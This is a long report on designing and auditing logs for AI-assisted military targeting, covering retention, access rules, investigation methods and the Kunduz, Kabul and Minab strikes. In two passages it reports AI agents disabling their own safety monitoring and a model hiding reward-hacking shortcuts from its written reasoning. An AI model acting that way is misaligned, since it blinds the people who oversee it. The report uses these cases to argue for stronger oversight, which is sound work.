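Under NIST's AU-11, organisations should keep audit records for as long as they need them for administrative, legal, audit or operational purposes, with no fixed period. For a strike, that could mean decades, because evidence of civilian deaths may emerge years later and many countries set no time limit on prosecuting war crimes. Organisations should keep records of strikes and detentions for at least as long as a court could hear a related case, and records behind a published assessment for as long as other products rely on it. For detections that nobody used, a year may be enough.

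Old records also have to remain readable. NIST suggests converting them to newer formats, keeping equipment that can read them and preserving the documents that explain them. The organisation should add new signatures before the old signing method becomes easy to break. Investigators may want to rerun the model, so the contract should require the supplier to keep each version available.

### Who may read, add and delete

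NIST recommends limiting control of the logging system to a small group of administrators, because someone who has wide access to a system and is also subject to its audits could turn off logging or alter the records. The targeting programs should be able to add log entries and investigators should be able to read them, but nobody should be able to edit them.

The system should also record who reads the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export of evidence, which shows who inspected what and when. Once a copy leaves the system, a chain of custody should list everyone who handled it, with the date and purpose of each transfer.

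Under NIST's AU-9(5), an organisation can apply dual authorisation to the log itself by requiring two authorised people to approve moving or deleting the audit records it selects. A US defence security requirement for operating systems, reproduced in STIGA View's *The operating system must enforce dual authorization for movement and/or deletion*, is stricter because it covers all audit information. The September 2025 edition, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), requires inspectors to report any system that does not enforce the rule. The US military therefore has a general two-person rule for deleting log records by hand, but none for acting on an AI output.

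The defence requirement exempts authorised automatic processes. This is reasonable for routine deletion, but an administrator could shorten the retention period from ten years to ten days and let the software delete the evidence. Changes to retention settings should therefore also need two people.

Deleting an entry from a chain normally breaks it. If the chain covers only fingerprints, with the contents in a separate store, two people can approve deleting an entry's contents while its fingerprint stays in place. A new entry then records who approved the deletion and why.

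### Keeping the AI system away from its own record

An AI system must not be able to alter, delete or switch off its own log. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Instructing a system in its prompt to leave the log alone is therefore not enough protection.

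A separate program should write the entries, using credentials the agent never holds. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that agents can accumulate access from one task to the next. They recommend "zero standing privilege", which means giving an agent access for a specific task and removing it automatically afterwards. Even temporary access should exclude the log and its settings. Otherwise, an agent repairing the targeting software might, for example, remove the logging code because it slows the program down.

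Before deployment, testers can run the agent on a copy of the system and give it ordinary maintenance tasks, such as "remove unused components" or "stop unnecessary alerts". If any of these tasks interrupts the log, the agent still has too much access.

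## Auditing a decision after the event

After a suspected mistake, auditors can use the log to find out what went wrong in a single decision. Between incidents, they can use it to check ordinary decisions for signs that approval has become a formality.

### Investigating one decision

An investigation can follow six steps:

1. Preserve the records. On the first day, someone outside the unit suspends automatic deletion and copies the log, the source files, the radio and chat recordings, and the model with its settings. Everyone involved writes down what they remember before they see the log or compare notes.
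2. Rebuild the timeline. Investigators put the log entries in order alongside outside records, such as radio traffic and door logs, and label each time as recorded or remembered.
3. Establish what each person could see. Investigators reconstruct each screen as it looked at the moment of decision.
4. Compare this with what was knowable. Some facts were on the screen, a search would have found others, and a drone flight might have revealed more in time. Nobody could have known the rest.
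5. Find the first point of failure. Investigators work backwards from the strike to the earliest error. For each error, they ask whether correcting it alone would probably have prevented the strike.
6. Separate data, model, reviewer and command errors, because each kind needs a different remedy.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge what was knowable. Once investigators know that a bomb hit a clinic, a queue of patients in the image looks obvious. Under the Rendulic rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Investigators can apply a similar test by mixing the original nomination with others and giving the set to ten officers of comparable experience, without telling them what happened. If eight of the ten approve the original nomination, the evidence or the procedure is probably more to blame than the individual.

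People speak more freely when their answers cannot lead to punishment. US military aviation keeps safety investigations separate from legal ones for this reason, and a targeting command could do the same.

### The warehouse strike investigated

In the careless version of the warehouse case, suppose the major approved the nomination at 09:44 on Monday and an aircraft bombed the clinic early on Wednesday. Investigators can use the log to establish the timeline and work out who saw the important facts.

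| Fact | Did the analyst see it? | Did the major see it? | Could they have found it before the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest report was 14 months old | No | No | Yes, by opening the reports |
| People were queuing at a side door | Possibly, with the image open for three minutes | No | Yes, in the image |
| The roof had a red crescent | No | No | Yes, with a drone flight |
| The lorries were carrying beds | No | No | Probably not from the air |

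The major had about 40 hours between the approval and the start of the strike window. In the careful version, the drone video arrived less than four hours after the major asked about the building's current use. Lack of time therefore does not explain why nobody checked.

The first recorded error came at 07:02, when the detection model labelled two civilian lorries as military transport. Correcting that label might not have prevented the strike, because the analyst could still have nominated a store for rocket motors. Correcting the summary at 07:41 almost certainly would have, because its claim about rocket motors was the reason for the attack. The investigators should report both errors and explain why the second mattered more.

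The missing no-strike entry could be an even earlier failure. If the charity had sent the clinic's coordinates to the command in October and nobody entered them, the errors began then. If nobody had told the command about the clinic, the entry was missing because the command did not know the clinic was there.

| Kind of error | How to recognise it | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An input was wrong, missing or out of date before the software used it | The no-strike list did not include the clinic |
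| Model | The software produced a wrong or misleading output from its inputs | One model mislabelled the lorries, and another left out the dates |
| Reviewer | Someone had the time and means to check but did not | The analyst opened no reports, and the major opened no sources |
| Command | Orders, staffing or settings made the error likely | The summary tool had to answer in one sentence, and the software accepted an approval without evidence |

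If the dates disappeared in 19 of 20 test runs with the one-sentence instruction and in 2 of 20 without it, the instruction would be a likely cause. The investigators would then ask who had approved it.

Auditors should also check the major's workload. If 60 nominations were waiting that morning, disciplining the major would leave the main problem, the workload, in place for the next officer.

### Checking for approvals that have become a formality

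Most careless approvals cause no visible harm, so a command that investigates only incidents will find the problem late. A monthly audit can compare five indicators for each team and shift.

| Indicator | Warning sign | How it can mislead | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Many approvals within seconds | Simple cases need little time | They leave the file open while doing something else |
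| Rejection rate | Almost no rejections | The originators may be sending only sound nominations | They reject a few unimportant cases |
| Evidence opened | Approvals without any original source | The reviewer may have read the source elsewhere | They open every file without reading it |
| Agreement between reviewers | Two people nearly always agree | Both may be right | They confer first, or disagree over trivial details |
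| Seeded errors caught | Reviewers miss many of them | The errors may be unusually hard or easy | They warn colleagues about suspected tests |

Auditors should look at the spread of review times as well as the average. If nine approvals take ten seconds each and the tenth takes an hour, the average is just over six minutes, which looks acceptable.

A rejection rate means little without an estimate of how many nominations are wrong. In the earlier illustration, 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, and the reviewer rejected 115, made up of 70 wrong ones and 45 sound ones. A colleague who rejected only two from a similar queue would probably not be checking much. Two rejections would be much less suspicious if only five nominations in the queue were wrong.

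Agreement between the originator and the authoriser is easy to misread. The originator has already endorsed every nomination that reaches the authoriser, so the rate at which they agree is just the authoriser's approval rate. To learn more, auditors have to give a sample of nominations to another qualified officer who cannot see the first decision.

Even then, some agreement is due to chance. Two officers who each approve 95% of nominations at random will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 92%, a statistic called kappa measures the improvement over chance:

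(0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Here, 92% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Even a high kappa would not show that the officers were right.

Auditors should not judge a reviewer careless on a single indicator. Fast approvals, unopened sources and many missed seeded errors are much stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. Staff will also learn to meet any metric that affects their careers, so auditors should first ask about workload, training and the display.

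### Seeded errors in a working queue

A seeded error is a known mistake that supervisors place in a reviewer's queue to measure how often reviewers catch it. Airports test screeners the same way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In targeting, a seeded error could be a nomination that presents a two-year-old report as current.

The obvious danger is that a reviewer approves the false nomination and someone attacks it. Seeding therefore needs strict limits:

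1. A team outside the unit builds the seeds from errors that reviewers have really made, and keeps the list secret from them.
2. The program that sends strike orders blocks every seed, and a named officer independently follows each one until its removal.
3. After the decision, the reviewer learns that the case was a test and sees what was wrong with it. The team removes the false information from every database that received it.
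4. The team stops seeding while reviewers are handling an emergency.

A unit that cannot guarantee the second safeguard should use a separate exercise queue. Reviewers will know they are being tested and will probably try harder, so their results may overstate how well they normally perform.

A small number of seeds gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%. A monthly ranking of individuals based on a few seeds each would mostly reflect luck.

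Seeds can also show whether two reviewers have the same blind spots, but both must judge every seed separately, because in normal work the authoriser never sees the errors that the originator caught. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 of 100 seeds, and 20 of those are the same. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about nine in common. The correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52, so the second reviewer catches far fewer of the first's misses than an independent reviewer would.

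### How many records to check

If a fault affects a share *p* of records, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one faulty record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of records contain a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The sample size required for that chance is roughly three divided by the fault rate, or about 60 records for a fault rate of 5% and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

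If auditors find no faults in a sample of 300 records, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. A command handling 1,000 nominations a day could still have nearly ten faulty ones every day. The 1% figure also holds only if auditors recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, they need about 600 records for the same chance of detecting a 1% fault rate, which would take 300 hours at 30 minutes per record.

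Someone outside the unit should choose the records at random after the month ends, so that nobody knows in advance which decisions auditors will check. Auditors should also examine every emergency override and every strike with a credible report of civilian deaths. They should keep those results separate, because cases chosen for their risk would make the overall fault rate look too high.

### Kunduz, 2015

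On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government building about 400 metres away, which US forces believed the Taliban held. Central Command released a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016.

The investigators had recordings of the crew's conversations, the coordinates the crew sent, and a no-strike list that included the hospital. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the list but did not notice the match. Software that checked the coordinates against the list could have caught the error.

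The crew had also taken off early without the no-strike list, and an equipment failure prevented the aircraft from sending video to headquarters during the attack. The investigation still established in detail how the crew came to attack the wrong building. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, but none faced criminal charges.

The legal dispute over the hospital attack remained unsettled. The military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. MSF asked for an independent inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, but the commission needed the consent of the US and Afghan governments and did not get it.

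### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The strike team had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours, believing it carried a bomb. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially called the strike "righteous".

The military had hours of drone video, but other evidence showed what the video meant. The New York Times obtained security camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace that showed him loading containers of water. The military admitted its mistake a week after the newspaper published its findings.

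The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike from outside the command responsible. Said found poor communication and confirmation bias, meaning that the team interpreted new information to fit what it already believed. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the missile launch, but Said considered the child easy to miss in real time. An investigation has to distinguish what was visible in the video from what the team could have known at the time.

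Said found no violation of the law and recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to question their conclusions, a role similar to that of an independent authoriser. The full review remained classified, and the Pentagon disciplined no one. The New York Times later obtained the strike video and parts of an earlier military investigation through freedom-of-information lawsuits.

In both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, people approved an attack on the wrong target when nobody had connected the evidence that would have stopped the attack. Neither strike is known to have involved AI recommendations.

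### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound, so a single stray missile is an unlikely explanation.

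A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site of the school had been hit. By 11 March, a preliminary assessment had put the US at fault. The formal investigation would include interviews with everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, according to NPR's reporting in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

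*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, describes a three-stage damage assessment. Analysts finished the first two stages within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

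CENTCOM also restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from them. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted the investigation's findings in April. The US official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's commander said on 19 May the inquiry was "coming to an end". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed news that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no release date.

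There is strong evidence that the targeting data were old. Satellite images showed separate entrances for the school by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anyone checking recent imagery could have seen that part of the site had changed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the military also blamed outdated targeting data in its preliminary findings.

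The more serious claim, from CNN's sources, is that senior commanders bypassed database alerts about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, but it relies on the same CNN report and so does not independently confirm the claim. The Decoder describes a separate failure, in which the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also reports targeting experts' suggestion that software could compare targets with public maps and send any conflicts to a person.

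AI's role is much less certain. According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by EconoTimes, unnamed participants in the internal review said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven then recommended it as a target, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven too much. Civilian-harm specialists reportedly never assessed the site. David Petraeus, a retired general who once commanded CENTCOM, believes that a person made the final decision.

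If Bloomberg's account is correct, the first error was in the data, and Maven passed it on. The staff's excessive trust would be a reviewer error, and ignoring the alerts for speed would be a command error. No published record shows what Maven displayed, whether the alerts appeared on the same screen or who dismissed them. Investigators could answer those questions with a log of the screen contents, data dates and sources opened.

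The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators considered US forces reckless. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), written for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". A criminal conviction would require stronger proof against a particular person.

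President Trump accepted in July that old intelligence might have played a part but doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. Signed records with copies held outside the command would make such doubts easier to resolve.

### Who can audit

The unit can start an audit first and understands its own procedures, but it is judging itself and may depend on the commander who approved the strike. Its best role is to preserve evidence and correct urgent faults. A later inquiry should not rely only on the unit's account.

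An inspector general can work outside that chain of command, as Said did. One who already holds copies of the log's fingerprints can also check whether anyone has altered it. But even when the investigator is independent, the decision to publish may not be. In the Minab case, an officer from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry, but CENTCOM kept control of the findings.

Some reviews should therefore begin automatically after a credible report of civilian deaths. Cohen gives a reason officials might hesitate to order one. A year earlier, the DIA had assessed damage to Iranian nuclear sites without a specific request. Its findings contradicted Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost the job.

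Congress can demand records, hold hearings and change the law. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers called for the Minab findings in July. About two dozen Democratic senators had asked for an unclassified account, and Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. A committee can compel an answer with a subpoena, which a letter cannot do, but issuing one usually requires the support of the committee's majority.

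Courts can compel testimony and punish individuals, though US courts have generally been reluctant to hear civil claims over military strikes abroad. Freedom-of-information cases can still make records public, as they did after the Kabul strike. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, notes that international courts could use the UN findings on Minab. The International Criminal Court would first need jurisdiction, and neither the US nor Iran is a member.

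Journalists, human rights groups and UN investigators can collect satellite images, video and witness accounts without the military's permission. They can often establish what a weapon hit and who died, and in Kabul they exposed a mistake that the military had defended. But they usually cannot see the targeting log, so it is much harder for them to show why someone approved the strike. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times about Minab and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

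## What makes these logs hard to audit

Even an auditor who gets access to a log may not be able to use it. Parts of it may be above the auditor's clearance or stored on a company's servers. The supplier may have withdrawn the model, and the conversation that decided the matter may have happened by telephone.

### Secrecy and the double black box

Governments divide secrets into compartments, and clearance for one does not give access to the others. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gave the example on a Lawfare podcast of a Justice Department official who is cleared for the nuclear secrets in a case they are working on, but not for a counterterrorism operation elsewhere.

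A strike nomination can easily draw on intelligence from several compartments. Suppose that, in the warehouse case, three of the nine reports came from intercepted calls and two from an allied service that forbids passing them on. An auditor without clearance for either group could read the major's approval but only four of the reports. If the newest report was one of the ally's, the auditor could not confirm the most important fact in the case, that the latest observation was 14 months old.

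In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks uses the title phrase for the combination of secrecy and AI. The first box is the classified decision, which Congress, the courts and the public struggle to see into. The second is the AI model, whose internal workings even programmers generally cannot follow. Deeks argues that AI makes existing oversight problems worse. Someone checking whether a secret strike was lawful and justified now also has to judge how good the software's advice was and who answers for its errors. The officials who made the decision may not know these things either, so declassifying their account would not be enough.

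This argument holds even if officials act in good faith, because Deeks's point is that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders with different aims can help correct. But Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* notes that outsiders such as courts and legislators have less expertise than the executive and often depend on it for information.

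A good log would record enough about the inputs, outputs and approvals to explain the warehouse error, but it would not show what happened inside the model. An overseer would also need permission to read it.

Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action. Congress could also demand regular reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations, or create a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. Deeks expects some help from allies and technology companies, because they see parts of these programmes and the government needs their cooperation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that companies face serious consequences for using that leverage. An ally that relies on American intelligence would probably be just as cautious about using its own.

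None of these measures would give one auditor the whole chain behind a strike. Seeing the whole chain would take a small team with clearance for every compartment involved. Where full clearance is impossible, the log could show less sensitive details, such as "intercepted call, September 2025", without identifying the telephone. But even a date can expose a source if only two people were in the room that day.

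Wei and Shu argue that allies in a coalition need compatible ways of exchanging source details and audit records, not identical models. A common format would let an ally's records fit into the log, but the ally would still have to agree to share them.

### Records that suppliers control

Governments often rent AI instead of owning it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 purchases at four US agencies, including the Pentagon, describes agencies buying AI as a service, with the supplier providing outputs on an ongoing basis. The supplier may then hold the request records and version history, and the contract determines what an investigator can demand.

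The government can obtain rights to data when it pays for some or all of a product's development. In 2025, the president ordered agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. Companies pay for most of the development of these products themselves, so the government may get fewer rights to the data.

Wei and Shu call the result "audit asymmetry". If the military can see a model's behaviour only through the supplier's documentation, it may not be able to work out why the system changed or suppressed an answer. If a supplier's filter had removed a sentence about patients from the warehouse summary, for example, the military's log would hold the shortened summary with no sign that anything had been removed. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, adds that trade secrecy makes it hard for the military to check targeting algorithms for biases that lead them to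 misidentify civilians.

In the best-documented case, the log was missing rather than withheld by a company. The case concerns Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, built the prototype with Palantir and other companies. In September 2025, months after the contract award, an internal Army memo warned that "we cannot see what users are doing". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of clearance, and no log tracked their actions.

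Anduril said the memo was out of date and the concerns had already been dealt with. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of the process of finding and reducing such risks, and the Brennan Center says the problem appears to have been mitigated. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of NGC2's common data layer, still in partnership with Palantir (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). The episode suggests that ordinary security reviews can catch a missing log, but also that a prototype can get quite far in development without one.

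The military can capture most of what it needs without learning any trade secrets, because a government-run gateway between the users and the model can copy every request and answer into a government store. Wei and Shu recommend a similar arrangement, in which the state owns the logging, routing and approval functions and treats each supplier's model as a replaceable part.

A gateway cannot record what happens on the supplier's side, so the contract has to give cleared investigators access to the supplier's filters, standing instructions and version history. GAO found that the four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including which contract terms on data rights worked. Each office may therefore have to negotiate from scratch. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

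### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator may want to run the model again to see whether it repeats a mistake, but the model may have changed or become unavailable. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Wei and Shu warn of "version drift", in which a supplier updates a model or its safety filters and the user's results change. A model can also become unavailable for political reasons. If agencies obeyed the president's order to stop using Claude, the Pentagon may no longer have access to it for an investigation of the February strikes on Iran.

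A log entry with the version number is not enough for a rerun. Someone has to keep the following:

| What to keep | Who probably holds it | What investigators cannot test without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Supplier | Whether this version makes the mistake |
| The software and type of chip that ran it | Supplier or cloud company | Whether tiny numerical differences changed the answer |
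| Standing instructions, settings and the random seed | Supplier or integrator | Whether a setting caused the fault |
| The documents as they read that day | Database owners | Whether the model overlooked evidence |
| The search index | Database owners | Why the search missed a document |
| Replies from other tools | The offices that run them | Why an agent took its next step |

The random seed is the number from which the software generates its "random" choices. With the same seed, it should make the same choices again.

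Investigators can use these materials to run a replay, giving the model the stored documents to see how it handles the original evidence. They can also do a live rerun, which lets the software search current databases and shows how the system behaves now. Confusing the two could be unfair to the people involved. In the warehouse case, a live rerun in December would find the correction and the proposed no-strike entry, and the new summary would probably mention the clinic. The analyst would then seem to have ignored a warning that did not exist in November.

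Even a complete replay may differ from the original. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard arithmetic software, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. Suppliers can keep the order of the calculations constant, but this usually makes the model slower.

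Small differences matter more with agents because each step depends on the last. If an agent has a 98% chance of repeating each of 20 steps exactly, it has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of repeating them all.

Investigators should treat reruns as a statistical test. If a model omits the dates in 10% of its summaries, one clean rerun is weak evidence that the fault is absent, and investigators need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

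The main difficulties in keeping a copy of the model are persuading the supplier to leave its most valuable product with a customer and keeping suitable chips working for decades. Storage is easier, because a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up one or two terabytes, less than a day of drone video in the earlier storage estimate.

### When the written reasoning misleads

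An auditor would naturally start with any reasoning the model wrote out, but it may leave out whatever actually produced the answer.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example from a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, meaning gaming the grading instead of doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

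Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that over the same training run, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while shortcut-related features in the solutions increased by 26%. An auditor who searched the reasoning for those terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

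In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to a targeting system. The model also mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of that run. An admission in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence of a shortcut, but a missing admission is only weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

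The same thing could happen in targeting without anyone intending it. A supplier might train a model to avoid phrases that annoy analysts, such as "I have not checked the dates". The model might then leave out the phrase but still not check the dates.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports the same caution. It reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models frequently used the hint to answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other cases, a model kept writing what looked like deliberation long after it had settled on its answer. The review also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An auditor could therefore put somewhat more trust in the working for a long fuel calculation than in a sentence explaining why an object looks like a launcher.

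Rerunning the model with and without one input is a better test, but it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. If all nine warehouse reports mention rocket motors, removing any one of them may change nothing, although together they determined the summary. Testing every combination of the nine reports would take 512 versions, or 10,240 runs at 20 runs each, which is feasible for one important strike but not for routine audits. These tests would also show only which reports mattered, not how the model used them.

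### Work outside the system

The log misses anything that people settle in a chat app, by phone or in a corridor. An analyst might call the major and say "This one's solid, just sign it", and the log would show two apparently independent approvals.

In the best-documented case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent operational details to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, about two hours before US strikes on the Houthis in Yemen on 15 March 2025. The group had 19 members, including a journalist from The Atlantic. The Pentagon's inspector general later asked for Hegseth's messages but received only a partial copy, because the chat's settings had automatically deleted others (DoD OIG, 2025). Investigators had to rely partly on the transcript The Atlantic published. Hegseth sent a written statement but declined an interview.

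Hegseth was sharing details of an approved operation through Signal, not authorising a target, so the case does not involve a missing approval. It shows how easily investigators can lose an official record and may need luck to recover it. The inspector general found that Hegseth had broken a rule against using a personal device for official business and that his office had not kept the messages as the law required.

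The practice is not new. A companion report by DoD OIG (2025) summarises seven earlier reports from 2021 to 2024. Another inspector general's report, quoted in Navy Times' *This is why Jan 6 Defense Department Army texts weren’t preserved* (2023), warned that unapproved apps let staff "conceal communications" and avoid scrutiny.

No recording system will capture every private conversation, but a command can reduce the problem by making the approved system as quick as a commercial app, recording the voice circuits in its operations centre and requiring a short log entry after any call about a nomination. After the Signal affair, the inspector general recommended better training for senior officials. Training helps people who do not know the rules, but people who find them inconvenient need to expect a penalty for breaking them.

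Some people will avoid the log because they fear prosecution. A major can avoid giving a prosecutor useful evidence by writing "target confirmed" instead of "no recent source, approved because of time pressure". Keeping safety interviews separate from prosecutions helps, but no military can lawfully promise immunity for war crimes, so honest entries will always carry some risk for the person who makes them.

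The log can also become a way to monitor staff, which gives officers a reason to game it. A command can ban individual log data from routine appraisals and let only auditors see names. The ban will be hard to enforce if the commander who writes the appraisals can also read the log.

### Too many records for too few auditors

Checking one day's 1,000 nominations at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Checking a random sample of 300 a month would take 150 hours, which is roughly one full-time job. Routine auditing is therefore feasible if someone is assigned to do it.

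The Pentagon is short of staff to oversee AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. At that time, the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That is 126 uses for each member of staff. The staff work on policy and assessment, not individual strikes, so the ratio measures general capacity for oversight and not the backlog of logs.

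The Pentagon's council for coordinating responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and the council still has no charter. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in three cases the respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address a staffing problem.

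Other offices that might use the logs have also come under pressure. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size, and the proposed budget cut would probably shrink it further. Yet the testing organisations need to do more. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports a GAO director's statement that the testing organisations' own modernisation plans called for new or revised policies.

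In March 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close its civilian-harm office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how to prevent such harm. Congress had required the centre by law, so the department could not simply abolish it, but could leave it with too few staff to do its work. Offices like these have specialist knowledge that a general auditor lacks, such as how a detection model fails in dust or how to recognise a clinic from the air.

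A simple program can find every approval where the reviewer opened no source, or every summary whose newest report is more than a year old. Auditors still have to judge whether the evidence supported the decision. Money for more auditors would help, but the oversight office already had seven authorised posts it had not filled.

### What a full log would show an enemy

A complete targeting log would be very valuable to an opponent because it would reveal which telephones the military listens to, which patterns trigger a nomination and how long approval takes. If the log showed that analysts ignore detections scored below 0.60, an enemy could test camouflage on a similar model until its launchers scored below that. The rejected nominations would also show which buildings the military knows about but will not attack.

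The danger increases when many applications share one system. NGC2 combines more than 40, and Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) warns that it could become one of the military's most attractive hacking targets. The Army's earlier memo described a serious risk that an intruder could gain lasting, undetectable access to the prototype.

Militaries have some good reasons to limit a log. For example, a captured device could expose a unit's methods, and allies may stop sharing intelligence if it ends up in a record that many people can read. Speed is a weaker reason. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth told senators "we absolutely have to stay ahead" on AI and gave targeting cycles as an example of where it helps. But automatic logging takes almost none of an operator's time. Written reasons take longer,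 though a few lines should not delay a planned strike.

Wider access to the logs could prevent deaths, because an error known to one command may be about to kill people in another. If a model mistakes lorries for launchers in one country, units using it elsewhere need to know immediately. Legislators need figures on rejections and overrides to judge whether two approvals are working. The families of people killed by mistake also have a strong claim to an explanation.

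Most of the conflict between secrecy and auditing concerns who may read the log, not what it should contain. A command could give a small audit team the full record, warn other units about errors without revealing the sources, give legislators detailed statistics and publish totals. Some records could also become public after a delay, since thresholds become less sensitive once a model is retired, but informants may need protection for the rest of their lives.

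Encryption helps protect the logs on captured devices. A field device can encrypt each entry with a public key, while headquarters keeps the private key needed to read it. Anyone who captures the device then gets unreadable files and perhaps the last few entries still in its memory. The unit cannot read its own older entries either, which could be a problem if it loses contact for days. The risk remains at headquarters, because an auditor has to combine the separate pieces to follow a decision, and a spy on the audit team would see the same combined record.

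### Which obstacles can be removed

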